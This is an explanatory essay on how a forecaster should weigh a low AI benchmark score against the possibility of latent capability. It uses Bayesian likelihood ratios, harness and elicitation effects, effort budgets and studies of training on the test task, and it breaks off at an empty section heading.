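# How much a low AI benchmark score should lower belief in latent capability, given developer effort

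## What a low score is, and how evidence changes belief

In March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that members of the public can solve at first sight without instructions (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The models may have lacked the abilities the games require, or perhaps no laboratory had yet trained a model on anything like the games.

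ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. When a model scores low, a forecaster usually needs to know whether that model could do the task after a stated, modest amount of extra work, such as a few weeks of engineering and a small set of training examples. This question is narrower than what AI cannot do, which is how people often read a low score. A skill that is missing from the test result but within reach of such work is a latent capability. A low score should normally lower belief in a latent capability, by an amount that depends on how the score came about and how often a model with that capability would have scored just as badly.

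### How a score comes about

A benchmark score depends on a trained model, a harness (the surrounding software, which sets the model's tools, memory and context), a prompt, a computing budget and a scoring rule. Evaluators choose most of these, and their choices differ.

GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is about as simple as benchmarks get. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collates benchmark results, found that the software libraries people use to run it each give the model a different instruction and use different settings for the randomness of its output. When Epoch AI tried several combinations on one open model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread is indistinguishable from chance on such a short test, so the prompt mattered little here.

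The harness matters more when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, switching only the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, two models from 2025. Technical faults also affect scores. Some companies that host models for evaluators returned error messages or cut answers short, and Epoch AI's experiment counted every such answer as wrong. With one host, the setting for reasoning effort never reached the model, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

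The computing budget limits how much reasoning a model may write before it answers, or how many steps it may take. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that a model can fail a problem and then solve it when the evaluator allows a longer chain of reasoning. Finally, the scoring rule may be a small program that picks out the letter of the chosen answer, a suite of tests that runs the model's code, or a second model that grades the answer.

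Evaluators have no settled way of making these choices. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. This is partly because evaluators want both to compare models fairly and to learn what each one can do. Giving every model the same prompt makes the comparison fair. But *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, cautions that a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, and many published scores come from tests with little of it.

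### Why models are readier for some domains than for others

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code, and in doing so acquires broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on a small, chosen set of data, such as worked solutions to problems. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program or a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

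These stages do not prepare a model equally well for every domain. The ARC Prize Foundation says current reasoning models can automate a domain under two conditions: pretraining must have covered the domain's knowledge well enough, and there must be an exact way to check answers. Programming meets both, with tests providing the exact check. Collecting the knowledge and building the checks is expensive, so the Foundation expects developers to invest first where the data, computing power and labour are available and the return is positive.

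The record up to early 2026 fits this. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that AI progressed most in mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and autonomous operation, and that gains came increasingly from refinements after pretraining. The same models still failed at counting objects. The Foundation makes the stronger claim that a model's reasoning remains bound to the domains it trained on. That is disputable, and how far skill carries over between domains matters a good deal. But a low score is ambiguous even on the weaker claim that two equally difficult domains can receive very unequal preparation, because the score alone does not separate difficulty from neglect.

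### Four causes of a low score

A low score can come about in at least four ways:

- The model lacks the skill, and no modest effort would supply it.
- The model never trained on such tasks but could soon learn them, much as a good programmer fails a test in an unfamiliar programming language and passes it a month later.
- The test setup blocked a skill that the model has.
- The scoring rule hid partial success.

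Only a real lack of the skill, beyond the reach of modest effort, rules out a latent capability.

Psychologists are familiar with blocked skills, and distinguish competence (the underlying capacity) from performance (what comes out on a given occasion). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the question. Language models can fail tests for similar reasons. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment on grammar by Hu and Frank that compared two methods. One method was to ask the model which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and tell it to reply with 1 or 2. The other was to compare the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences. The second method often gave better results, because a model can track grammar without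 being good at answering questions about it.

Unequal conditions can produce the same effect. In a study of deeply nested sentences, people did better than language models, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf also recount a less settled dispute, over letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet, saw the models' scores fall, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did unreliably without a programming tool. The fall in scores fits both explanations. To choose between them, researchers need a further test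 that gives the models help only with the counting.

The ARC Prize Foundation scores each level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squaring the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many earns 4%. The Foundation stops the attempt at about that point. A total near zero can therefore include levels that the model solved slowly. The *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), a set of geometry tasks, also tries to sort failures by type, since scores alone do not explain them. In one failed attempt, the model's answer was right at all but one position. In another, the model's response described the problem as computationally infeasible and left the answer empty. The benchmark counted both as failures, but they are very different evidence about what the model could do next month.

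Someone determined to believe in a hidden skill can blame the prompt for any failure, and *Agentic Large Language Models* warns against reading human-like abilities into models too easily. The remedy is to estimate how probable the failure would have been if the model had the skill.

### Odds, prior and posterior

Suppose someone has lost a ring, and it is as likely to be in the garden as not. In 100 such cases, the ring would be in the garden in 50 and elsewhere in the other 50. The odds that it is in the garden are the chances for divided by the chances against, which here is 50 to 50, or 1 to 1. These are the prior odds, meaning the odds before any new evidence.

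The owner now walks once across the lawn at dusk and finds nothing. If the ring is in the garden, a walk like that would find it only one time in ten. So in the 50 cases with the ring in the garden, the owner finds it in 5 and misses it in 45. In the other 50 cases, the owner always finds nothing. That makes 95 cases without a find, and the ring is in the garden in 45 of them. The posterior odds, the odds after the evidence, are 45 to 50, so the probability has dropped only from 50% to 47%.

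A good metal detector would find a ring in the garden nine times in ten, so the search fails in only 5 of the 50 garden cases. After a failed search, the posterior odds are 5 to 50, and the probability that the ring is in the garden falls to 9%.

The calculation has a general form, known as Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the walk at dusk it is 0.9 divided by 1, or 0.9. For the metal detector it is 0.1. The ratio does not depend on the owner's initial odds, so two people who disagree about whether the ring is in the garden can still agree on how strongly a failed search counts against it. Someone who had good reason to suspect the garden, and started at odds of 4 to 1, would multiply those odds by the same ratios and get a probability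 of 78% after the walk or 29% after the metal detector.

For a benchmark, the claim is that the model has the latent capability, and the evidence is the low score. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the low score if the capability is present, divided by its probability if the capability is absent. A ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged, and a ratio near 0 reduces it almost to zero. Unlike a search for a ring, which can't succeed if the ring isn't there, a benchmark question can be answered correctly by luck. A model without the skill will guess right one time in four on a question with four options.

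### When a failed search is evidence of absence

Failing to find evidence that a hypothesis makes more likely should lower belief in that hypothesis, so the popular motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong if read strictly. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives a short proof. Suppose bear tracks in the snow around a cabin are more likely if a bear has visited than if none has. The probabilities of tracks and no tracks add up to one in each case, so a lack of tracks must be less likely if a bear has visited than if none has. The likelihood ratio for "no tracks" is therefore below 1, and anyone who looks and finds none should lower the odds that a bear has visited.

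The proof has conditions, and they matter more for benchmarks than the proof does. Somebody has to look for tracks, because if nobody goes outside, the chance of seeing any is about zero with or without a bear, and the ratio is 1. Background knowledge also matters. If a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, clean snow is equally likely either way. As Stephens says, the proof also doesn't settle how far the odds should fall. That depends on how likely the search was to succeed.

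Dugald Bell, the geologist credited with the motto, seems to have understood this. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the saying to an 1895 exchange about whether glaciers had carried certain boulders to England, in which one writer attributed it to Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued that the sea had never covered the land in question, because it would have left marks all over the country and those marks were missing.

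Brewer objects to considering only probabilities. Geologists who study the remote past rarely expect traces to survive, yet some of them treat the absence of certain rocks as evidence that plate tectonics began late. Brewer defends this practice because it pushes others to investigate whether such rocks would have survived. That is a good reason to do more research, but it doesn't justify moving the odds further than the likelihood ratio allows. Similarly, a very low score on a poor test may justify developing a better test without justifying much change in belief.

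The chance that a search would succeed is itself an estimate, and it can be wrong. When Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, it carried two flight recorders, each with an underwater sound beacon. Two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) explain how they later took this result into account. They estimated a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within range and an 80% chance that a beacon had survived the crash. The search therefore had a 72% chance of success if the beacons survived or failed together, and 92% if they did so independently. The analysts gave the first case three times the weight of the second, which produced an overall chance of 77%, so they multiplied the weight of every spot the ships had covered by 0.23.

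The wreck lay in the area that the ships had covered. Investigators recovered one of the beacons, connected it to a fully charged battery and got no signal. A search with a 77% chance of success fails about one time in four, so one miss does not prove that estimate wrong. But suppose 100 planes crash inside the covered area, and the beacons on each plane either all work or all fail. In 20 of the crashes the beacons are dead, and in 8 of the other 80 the ships miss a working beacon. Dead beacons therefore account for 20 of the 28 failed searches, and sending the ships over the same water again would do little good. Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have estimated the location of the wreck and the failure of the beacons together. Several low scores from the same faulty harness are likewise closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

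The analysts had made a more generous allowance for an earlier part of the search. Aircraft and ships had looked for floating debris for almost six days without finding any. This seemed so unlikely on the analysts' assumptions that they gave a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for reasons unknown to them. Even a spot from which the searchers should certainly have seen debris therefore kept at least 70% of its weight after the search failed. A forecaster can treat a benchmark in the same way. If there is a 70% chance that the test setup would have stopped any model from passing, a low score cannot reduce a 50% chance of latent capability to below about 41%.

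## Stating the claim and writing down the likelihood ratio

Two people who disagree about whether a model "can really do" a task may have different amounts of developer effort in mind. To make the claim testable, we need to specify a model, a target score T and an effort budget B. Claim C is then that the model would reach T within B. For example, C might be that a model released in March would answer at least half of a benchmark's unseen questions correctly if two engineers worked on it for four weeks, with $20,000 of computing and 1,000 training examples.

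The word "unseen" is necessary. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying human players' moves. If the budget allowed this, C would be true of any model and not worth asking about.

C must also specify how reliable the success must be. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a fixed computing budget. It counts a task as feasible only if that probability exceeds a set level, which excludes lucky guesses. The budget matters here too, because a model that solves a task in one attempt out of 50 has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Whether that reaches T depends on whether B covers 100 attempts and a way to recognise the right answer among them.

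### A ladder of effort

Most questions about latent capability concern one of five budgets:

1. Better settings for the same model, such as a clearer prompt, more reasoning or more attempts. This takes hours or days.
2. A better harness, with suitable tools and memory. This takes days or weeks of engineering.
3. Light fine-tuning on hundreds or thousands of examples, which takes weeks.
4. A full developer push, in which a laboratory collects data, builds automatic graders and runs reinforcement learning for months.
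5. A new training method, which nobody can price in advance.

Each budget includes the smaller ones, so C can only become more probable further down the list. Settings, harnesses and light fine-tuning count as modest effort under the definition of "latent capability". A full developer push is closer to building the laboratory's next model.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws the line differently. It calls a capability latent only if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Someone using that definition and someone whose budget includes fine-tuning can agree on every fact about a model but still disagree about whether a capability is latent.

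The same low score can be strong evidence that a model can't reach T on a small budget but barely lower the probability that it could on a large one. Suppose 50 out of 100 models could reach T with good settings alone. Another 10 would also need a better harness, 10 would need light fine-tuning, 20 would need a full developer push, and the last 10 would need a new training method. An evaluator tests all 100 with the standard harness and fairly good settings. Of the first 50, 45 pass, and the other 55 models all score low.

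| Effort allowed, up to | Able to reach T, among all 100 | Able to reach T, among the 55 that scored low |
|---|---|---|
| Better settings | 50% | 9% |
| Better harness | 60% | 27% |
| Light fine-tuning | 70% | 45% |
| Full developer push | 90% | 82% |

The test could hardly have detected the capability in a model that needed fine-tuning to show it, so a low score is no evidence that such a model lacks it. C includes more of these models when its budget is larger, so a low score is then weaker evidence against C.

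These numbers are invented, but real scores can behave the same way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives results for one model at six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes, the scores ran from 17.5% to 62.7%. More reasoning did not always help, as the model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but 17.5% at the low setting. With a second harness, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, it scored at least 96.7% at every level. If T is 90%, the model reached it only with the second harness.

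A better harness does not always raise a low score. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for ARC-AGI-3, and the ARC Prize Foundation reports that it raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the score stayed at 0.0%. Because both scores were 0.0% without the harness, they could not show which one it would raise.

### Performance without preparation, or potential after it

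The ARC Prize Foundation would object to having an effort budget at all. It defines general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that nobody designed or trained the system to solve. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, it therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and kept scores from special harnesses off its official ranking. Its testing policy is that test takers must not know what the test will be. On this view, the test is fair only if laboratories have not prepared their models for it, and a low score without preparation is a measure of general intelligence.

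The argument comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, who later co-founded the Foundation. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used general intelligence to learn it. A chess program's developers can instead supply the skill themselves, and then its play is evidence of their intelligence. Developers can get around intelligence tests just as easily. In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind such tests contain. Chollet objects that the developers of programs like this have solved the test problems themselves. Human intelligence tests rest on the assumption that people do not practise for them, and Chollet wants the same for machines, with tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

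The opposing view starts from the fact that some models are better prepared for a benchmark than others. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, point out that a worse model may score higher on a test because it was better prepared for it. To give every model the same preparation, they fine-tuned 61 open models separately on the training examples of each of 24 benchmarks, then compared scores before and after. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks typically ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and about 88% afterwards. Unequal preparation had apparently caused much of the earlier disagreement.

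That is good evidence that untargeted scores reflect both ability and preparation. It does not show that the low scorers had latent capabilities, because a ranking can be perfectly consistent even if every model falls short of T. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears. *On the Measure of Intelligence* accepts that task performance is the right measure when the only aim is to do the task. Zhang and colleagues do not want to replace untargeted testing, which they consider useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy. Since testing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize has committed to reporting scores from both harnesses because it considers them useful for answering different questions.

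A low score in a neglected domain is strong evidence for a buyer who wants to know how a model will cope with surprises when no engineer is on hand, because that buyer should care about the unprepared score. It is weak evidence for a forecaster who wants to know whether AI will be doing some kind of paid work next year. The forecaster should care about potential, since anyone who stands to profit will do the preparation. A low unprepared score today may also be a poor guide even to unprepared scores a year from now, because the ARC Prize Foundation expects the most general harness ideas to be built into the models. This happened with chain-of-thought prompting, which began as a technique outsiders used with models and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

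### What it means to have a capability

One old proposal in the philosophical debate over "can", usually traced to G. E. Moore, is that "she can do it" means "she would do it if she chose to". C has the same conditional form, with an effort budget in place of the choice.

Millière and Rathkopf define a model's competence as its computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition correctly counts a student who knows the material but panics in the exam as competent, because the student would pass without the panic. But it doesn't limit how much help ideal conditions can include. A student who has never studied the subject would also pass under conditions that included a year of lessons, and nobody would call that student competent now. An effort budget specifies how much help is too much.

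It also helps with cases of partial skill. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments on small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A network could develop a general method while the answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with its output. It did well on new problems only after further training had removed the memorised answers. On their account, the network had the competence before it performed well. C would be true of the network if that further training fitted within B, which someone can check without first settling what competence is.

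*Agentic Large Language Models* argues that one success does not establish a capability either. A student can pass a test by cheating, for example. So a test needs two error rates: how often models with the capability fail, and how often models without it pass.

### The ratio for a low score

Let s be the sensitivity, the probability that a model passes the test if C is true. Let f be the false-pass rate, the probability that it passes if C is false. Passing means scoring at least T, and anything less is a low score. A model either passes or scores low, so the probability of a low score is 1 − s if C is true and 1 − f if C is false. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second:

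likelihood ratio of a low score = (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Doctors use the same formula for a negative test result, where 1 − f is called specificity. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* (Boyles, Lynen and colleagues, 2020) applies it to an infection of the lining of the brain that is nearly always fatal without treatment. The rapid tests for it almost never give a false positive, so f is close to zero, but they miss many real cases. In one study, the sensitivity of the traditional microscope test ranged from 12% to 47% between sites, because the results depend heavily on the operator. The newest molecular test detects about 90% of cases.

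Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 60% chance of having the disease. A negative result from the molecular test has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1 and lowers that chance to 13%. A negative result from the microscope test at the worst site has a ratio of about 0.88 and lowers it only to 57%. Both results are reported simply as "negative". A test's sensitivity depends on how it was carried out, and the same is true of a benchmark run.

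The false-pass rate, f, depends on T. On GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options, a model that guesses every answer reaches 25% about half the time and almost never reaches 40%. Leaked answers can also produce false passes. Evaluators who worry about exaggerated claims try to keep f low. In its policy, ARC Prize cites reducing false positives as a reason for testing humans and AI under the same conditions, with tools off by default. But switching off tools also lowers s for any claim whose budget includes them, which can easily make a failure uninformative.

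### A simple model of sensitivity

Nobody can look up s for a new benchmark, so a forecaster has to build it from parts. The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It uses three probabilities, each of which assumes that C is true:

- a is the chance that developer attention had prepared the model for the task before the test.
- t is the chance that transfer from training on other tasks had prepared it.
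- q is elicitation quality, the chance that the test let a prepared model show its skill.

The model is unprepared only if both routes failed, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − t). It is therefore prepared with probability 1 − (1 − a)(1 − t). To pass, it must be prepared and the test must let the skill show:

s = q[1 − (1 − a)(1 − t)]

Suppose the prior probability of C, that light fine-tuning would be enough, is 0.6 and the false-pass rate is 0.02. In a neglected domain with a mediocre harness, a might be 0.1, t 0.2 and q 0.5. The chance that neither route prepared the model is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the chance that at least one did is 0.28. Multiplying by q gives s = 0.14. The likelihood ratio is then (1 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.02), or about 0.88, which lowers the odds of C from 1.5 to 1.32 and its probability from 0.60 to 0.57.

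Suppose instead that several laboratories have worked hard on the domain and the evaluator has used a good harness, so a is 0.9, t is still 0.2 and q is 0.9. The chance that neither route prepared the model is 0.08, so s is 0.9 × 0.92, or 0.83. The ratio is 0.18, and the probability of C falls from 0.60 to 0.21, even if this model received the same score as the previous one.

Other combinations, with the same prior and false-pass rate, show which inputs matter when:

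| Case | a | t | q | s | Ratio | Probability of C after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected, mediocre harness | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Neglected, good harness | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Neglected, strong transfer, mediocre harness | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Neglected, strong transfer, good harness | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
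| Targeted, mediocre harness | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Targeted, good harness | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

A better harness hardly changes the result in a neglected domain with little transfer, because the model probably has no ready skill for it to elicit, but it matters a lot in a targeted domain, since s can never exceed q. Transfer may be the most important input in practice. If general skill carries over well, neglect is a much weaker reason to discount a low score.

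The formula assumes that attention and transfer are independent, given C. They may well be correlated, since laboratories with large budgets tend to have both. Correlation has a limited effect on the result, because the chance that at least one route worked always lies between the larger of a and t and their sum (or 1, if the sum is greater). In the neglected case, the final probability stays between 0.57 and 0.58. In the targeted case it varies more, from 0.13 to 0.23, but is still low.

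The formula also assumes that q is the same however the model came to be prepared. But a developer who has trained a model for a domain has probably also learned which prompts and tools work there. Developer attention would then raise both q and a, so a forecaster who changes one should usually change the other.

The formula ignores the possibility that a capable model passes by luck. If C is true but the skill did not show, the model might still pass by chance, at the same rate f as an incapable one. The probability of a low score given C is then (1 − s)(1 − f), so the factor (1 − f) cancels and the ratio is 1 − s. In the neglected case, that changes the ratio from 0.88 to 0.86. As long as the false-pass rate is small, it has little effect on how to interpret a low score, although it is crucial for interpreting a high one.

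Pass or fail is also a crude summary of a score. If T is 50%, scores of 45% and 0% are both failures. Suppose that in the neglected case 30% of the failures by models with the capability are near misses, against 10% of the failures by models without it. A near miss then has probability 0.86 × 0.3 if C is true and 0.98 × 0.1 if C is false, a ratio of 2.6. It raises the probability of C from 0.60 to 0.80, while a score near zero lowers it to 0.51. Because 0.57 is an average over both kinds of failure, a forecaster who has seen the actual score should use that score instead.

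How much the likelihood ratio matters depends on the decision. Boyles and colleagues recommend that doctors first work out how probable a disease must be to justify treatment. They cite a study of patients with HIV in which that threshold ranged from about 51% for a very stable patient to zero for a very unstable one. If the probability would stay above the threshold after a negative result, the result should not stop the treatment. Similarly, suppose a company would pay for fine-tuning if the chance of success were at least 10%. With a ratio of 0.88, a low score changes the decision only if the prior was between 10% and about 11%, whereas with a ratio of 0.18 it does so for priors between 10% and about 39%.

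### When nobody knows how much effort went in

Laboratories often do not publish what they trained on, so a forecaster may think it equally likely that a domain was neglected (the first row of the table) or targeted (the last row). The low score is also evidence about which case is real, so averaging the answers for the two cases, 0.57 and 0.21, to get 0.39 is a mistake.

Suppose there are 1,000 models, half in neglected domains and half in targeted ones, and C is true of 300 in each half. In the neglected half, 454 models score low, and C is true of 258 of them. In the targeted half, most of the capable models pass, so only 248 score low, and C is true of 52 of them. Altogether, 702 models score low, and C is true of 310 of them, or 44%. A low score makes neglect more likely, since neglected domains produce more low scores.

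The shortcut is to average the probabilities of a low score before applying Bayes' theorem. If C is true, the averaged probability is 0.516, the mean of 0.86 and 0.172. If C is false, the probability is 0.98 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is 0.53, and the probability of C is again 0.44.

The weights in that average should be the probabilities of neglect and targeting among models for which C is true. Here each is one half. If laboratories tend to find and exploit the domains where models have promise, targeting should get more than half the weight, and the answer falls below 0.44.

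### Neglect as evidence

Neglect can explain a low score even if C is true, but if developers avoid tasks that look hopeless, neglect is also a reason to doubt C.

Suppose developers neglect a domain with probability 0.5 if C is true and 0.7 if C is false. Learning that they neglected it multiplies the odds of C by 0.5 / 0.7, or 0.71. The odds after the low score in a neglected domain were 1.32, so they fall to 0.94, and the probability of C falls from 0.57 to 0.48. The ratio for the low score was 0.88, so in this example the neglect is stronger evidence against C than the low score is. The two ratios can be multiplied because the 0.88 already assumes that the domain was neglected.

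The figures of 0.5 and 0.7 are guesses, and the right ones depend on why developers stayed away. If a domain has few paying customers, its neglect is almost no evidence of difficulty, and the ratio is close to 1. If developers stayed away because no program can check the answers, neglect is stronger evidence of difficulty, particularly when the budget in C depends on reinforcement learning. If a laboratory quietly tried and gave up, the domain only looks neglected, so the true value of a is high and the low score deserves much more weight.

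Neglect should count only once. Someone who knew that no laboratory had worked on the domain when choosing the prior of 0.6 has already allowed for that neglect and should leave the estimate at 0.57.

### Five failures are not always five pieces of evidence

Five low scores justify multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio five times only if the failures are independent once the truth of C is fixed, and benchmark failures rarely are. With the numbers for the targeted domain, treating them as independent would lower the probability of C from 0.60 to about 1 in 4,000.

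Suppose the five tests cover different tasks in the domain and the model's preparation for each is independent, but all five use the same harness. There is a 10% chance that the harness blocks this model, and if so, it blocks the model on all five tests. If C is true, the probability of five failures is then just over 0.1, almost entirely because of the harness. If C is false, the probability is 0.98 to the fifth power, or 0.90. The ratio is 0.11, and the probability of C is about 14%, hundreds of times higher than 1 in 4,000. If the tests also share the same gap in the model's training, even 14% is too low.

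The same thing happens with medical tests. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree for reasons other than the disease, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first. With the shared harness, a capable model has an 83% chance of passing the first test. If it fails, a faulty harness becomes much more likely, and the model's chance of passing the next test falls to 39%. A second failure is therefore weaker evidence against capability than the first.

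*Bayesian updating and sequential testing* warns doctors that repeating a test under the same conditions at about the same time may not give an independent observation, and says that a different kind of test is a better follow-up. For AI models, that means changing whatever the earlier failures had in common. Another benchmark on the same harness can add very little evidence. If the harness is the main suspected cause of the failures, one run of the original benchmark on a new harness built by somebody else gives more evidence than several more failures on the old one.

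## Judging how much attention developers had given the domain

Laboratories seldom publish their training data, so outsiders have to use indirect signs to estimate *a*, the chance that developer attention had prepared the model. It helps to know what developers do when they work on a domain and how much that work changes scores.

### How attention raises scores

Developers can begin giving a domain attention when they choose text for pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten standard benchmarks, then trained models on the top tenth. These models needed 35–55% as much compute to match models trained on the best existing selections of web text, and about 21% as much to match models trained on unfiltered text.

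Selecting training text for a single benchmark had larger effects. One model, trained on text resembling the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, scored 53% on MMLU. Another model of the same size, trained with the same amount of compute on text selected for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scored 29% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. The difference arose in pretraining, so it does not show that light fine-tuning could close the gap.

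Developers can also train on material in the test's format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) gives several examples. The Qwen and Olmo 1.7 teams put instruction data (requests paired with good answers) into pretraining, and the StableLM 2 team rewrote some of its pretraining text to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams compared data mixtures by their benchmark scores, which steers a model towards the benchmarks even without practice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call all of this "training on the test task", by which they mean using knowledge of the kind of task a benchmark sets, but not its test questions, when training a model. They regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

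Models can write their own practice tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation describes a loop in which a model invents tasks like those in the benchmark and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The loop can produce millions of tasks, enough that little in the domain would be new to the model, but it needs a reliable checker. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a smaller set of 1,535 training tasks for agents, which its developers checked for overlap with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. This check is meant to catch leaked questions, so the remaining tasks can still prepare a model for the same kind of work.

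Reinforcement learning requires an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, and tasks with an automatic grader. In early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered accounts of the market for these environments and tasks from 18 people at laboratories and the startups that supply them. Most put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost around $300,000.

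Buyers also want tasks that the model already solves sometimes, because if every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. So a laboratory may skip a domain for the purely practical reason that its model scores zero there, even if a few hundred worked examples would have been enough for the model to start solving some tasks.

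### The comparison of 56 models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much training on the test task matters. They tested 56 base models (pretrained but not separately fine-tuned), with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of multi-step math problems. They split the models at November 2023 because technical reports from about that time begin to mention practices that amount to training on the test task.

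Newer models often have more computing behind them, so a plain comparison of averages would be unfair. The researchers instead fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log K − k) + θN

Here r is the accuracy from guessing, K is the pretraining compute, k is the value of log K at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and α is how fast they rise from there. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. That lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

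The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to about half a point on both tests, indistinguishable from zero. Older models gained much more than newer ones, and some that had been guessing improved by double digits. Models with more pretraining compute still scored higher, and compute predicted scores more closely than before, so fine-tuning had not simply brought every model to the same level.

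To check whether fine-tuning was hiding some other difference between the newer and older models, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice data. The copies beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much like the newer models had. When the researchers then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, this artificial lead also disappeared.

The other check changed the tests instead of the models. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, and HellaSwag normally do not show the model the possible answers. The evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the four answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Their lead on MMLU disappeared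 when the researchers stopped listing the answers. Newer models were mainly better at multiple choice. Leaked test questions would be a poor explanation for a lead that depends on whether the answers are listed.

The most useful case for interpreting a low score is Pythia, an older family of open models whose training text probably contained little that resembled the tests. Every Pythia model scored about as well as guessing, so the larger models seemed no better than the smaller ones. After equal fine-tuning of all three families, Pythia followed much the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, which had looked far better before.

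The amount of fine-tuning matters for the effort budget. Without fine-tuning, older models needed about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining to score above chance on MMLU. Fine-tuning on 6,400 examples, already the upper end of light fine-tuning, cut this requirement by a little more than half, while 64,000 examples cut it by a factor of 23. If claim C allows only a thousand examples, these results therefore don't show that fine-tuning within that budget could have closed the whole gap.

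All these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar results for 36 instruction and chat models and for five harder benchmarks, but those models date from the same period.

### Evidence from newer models

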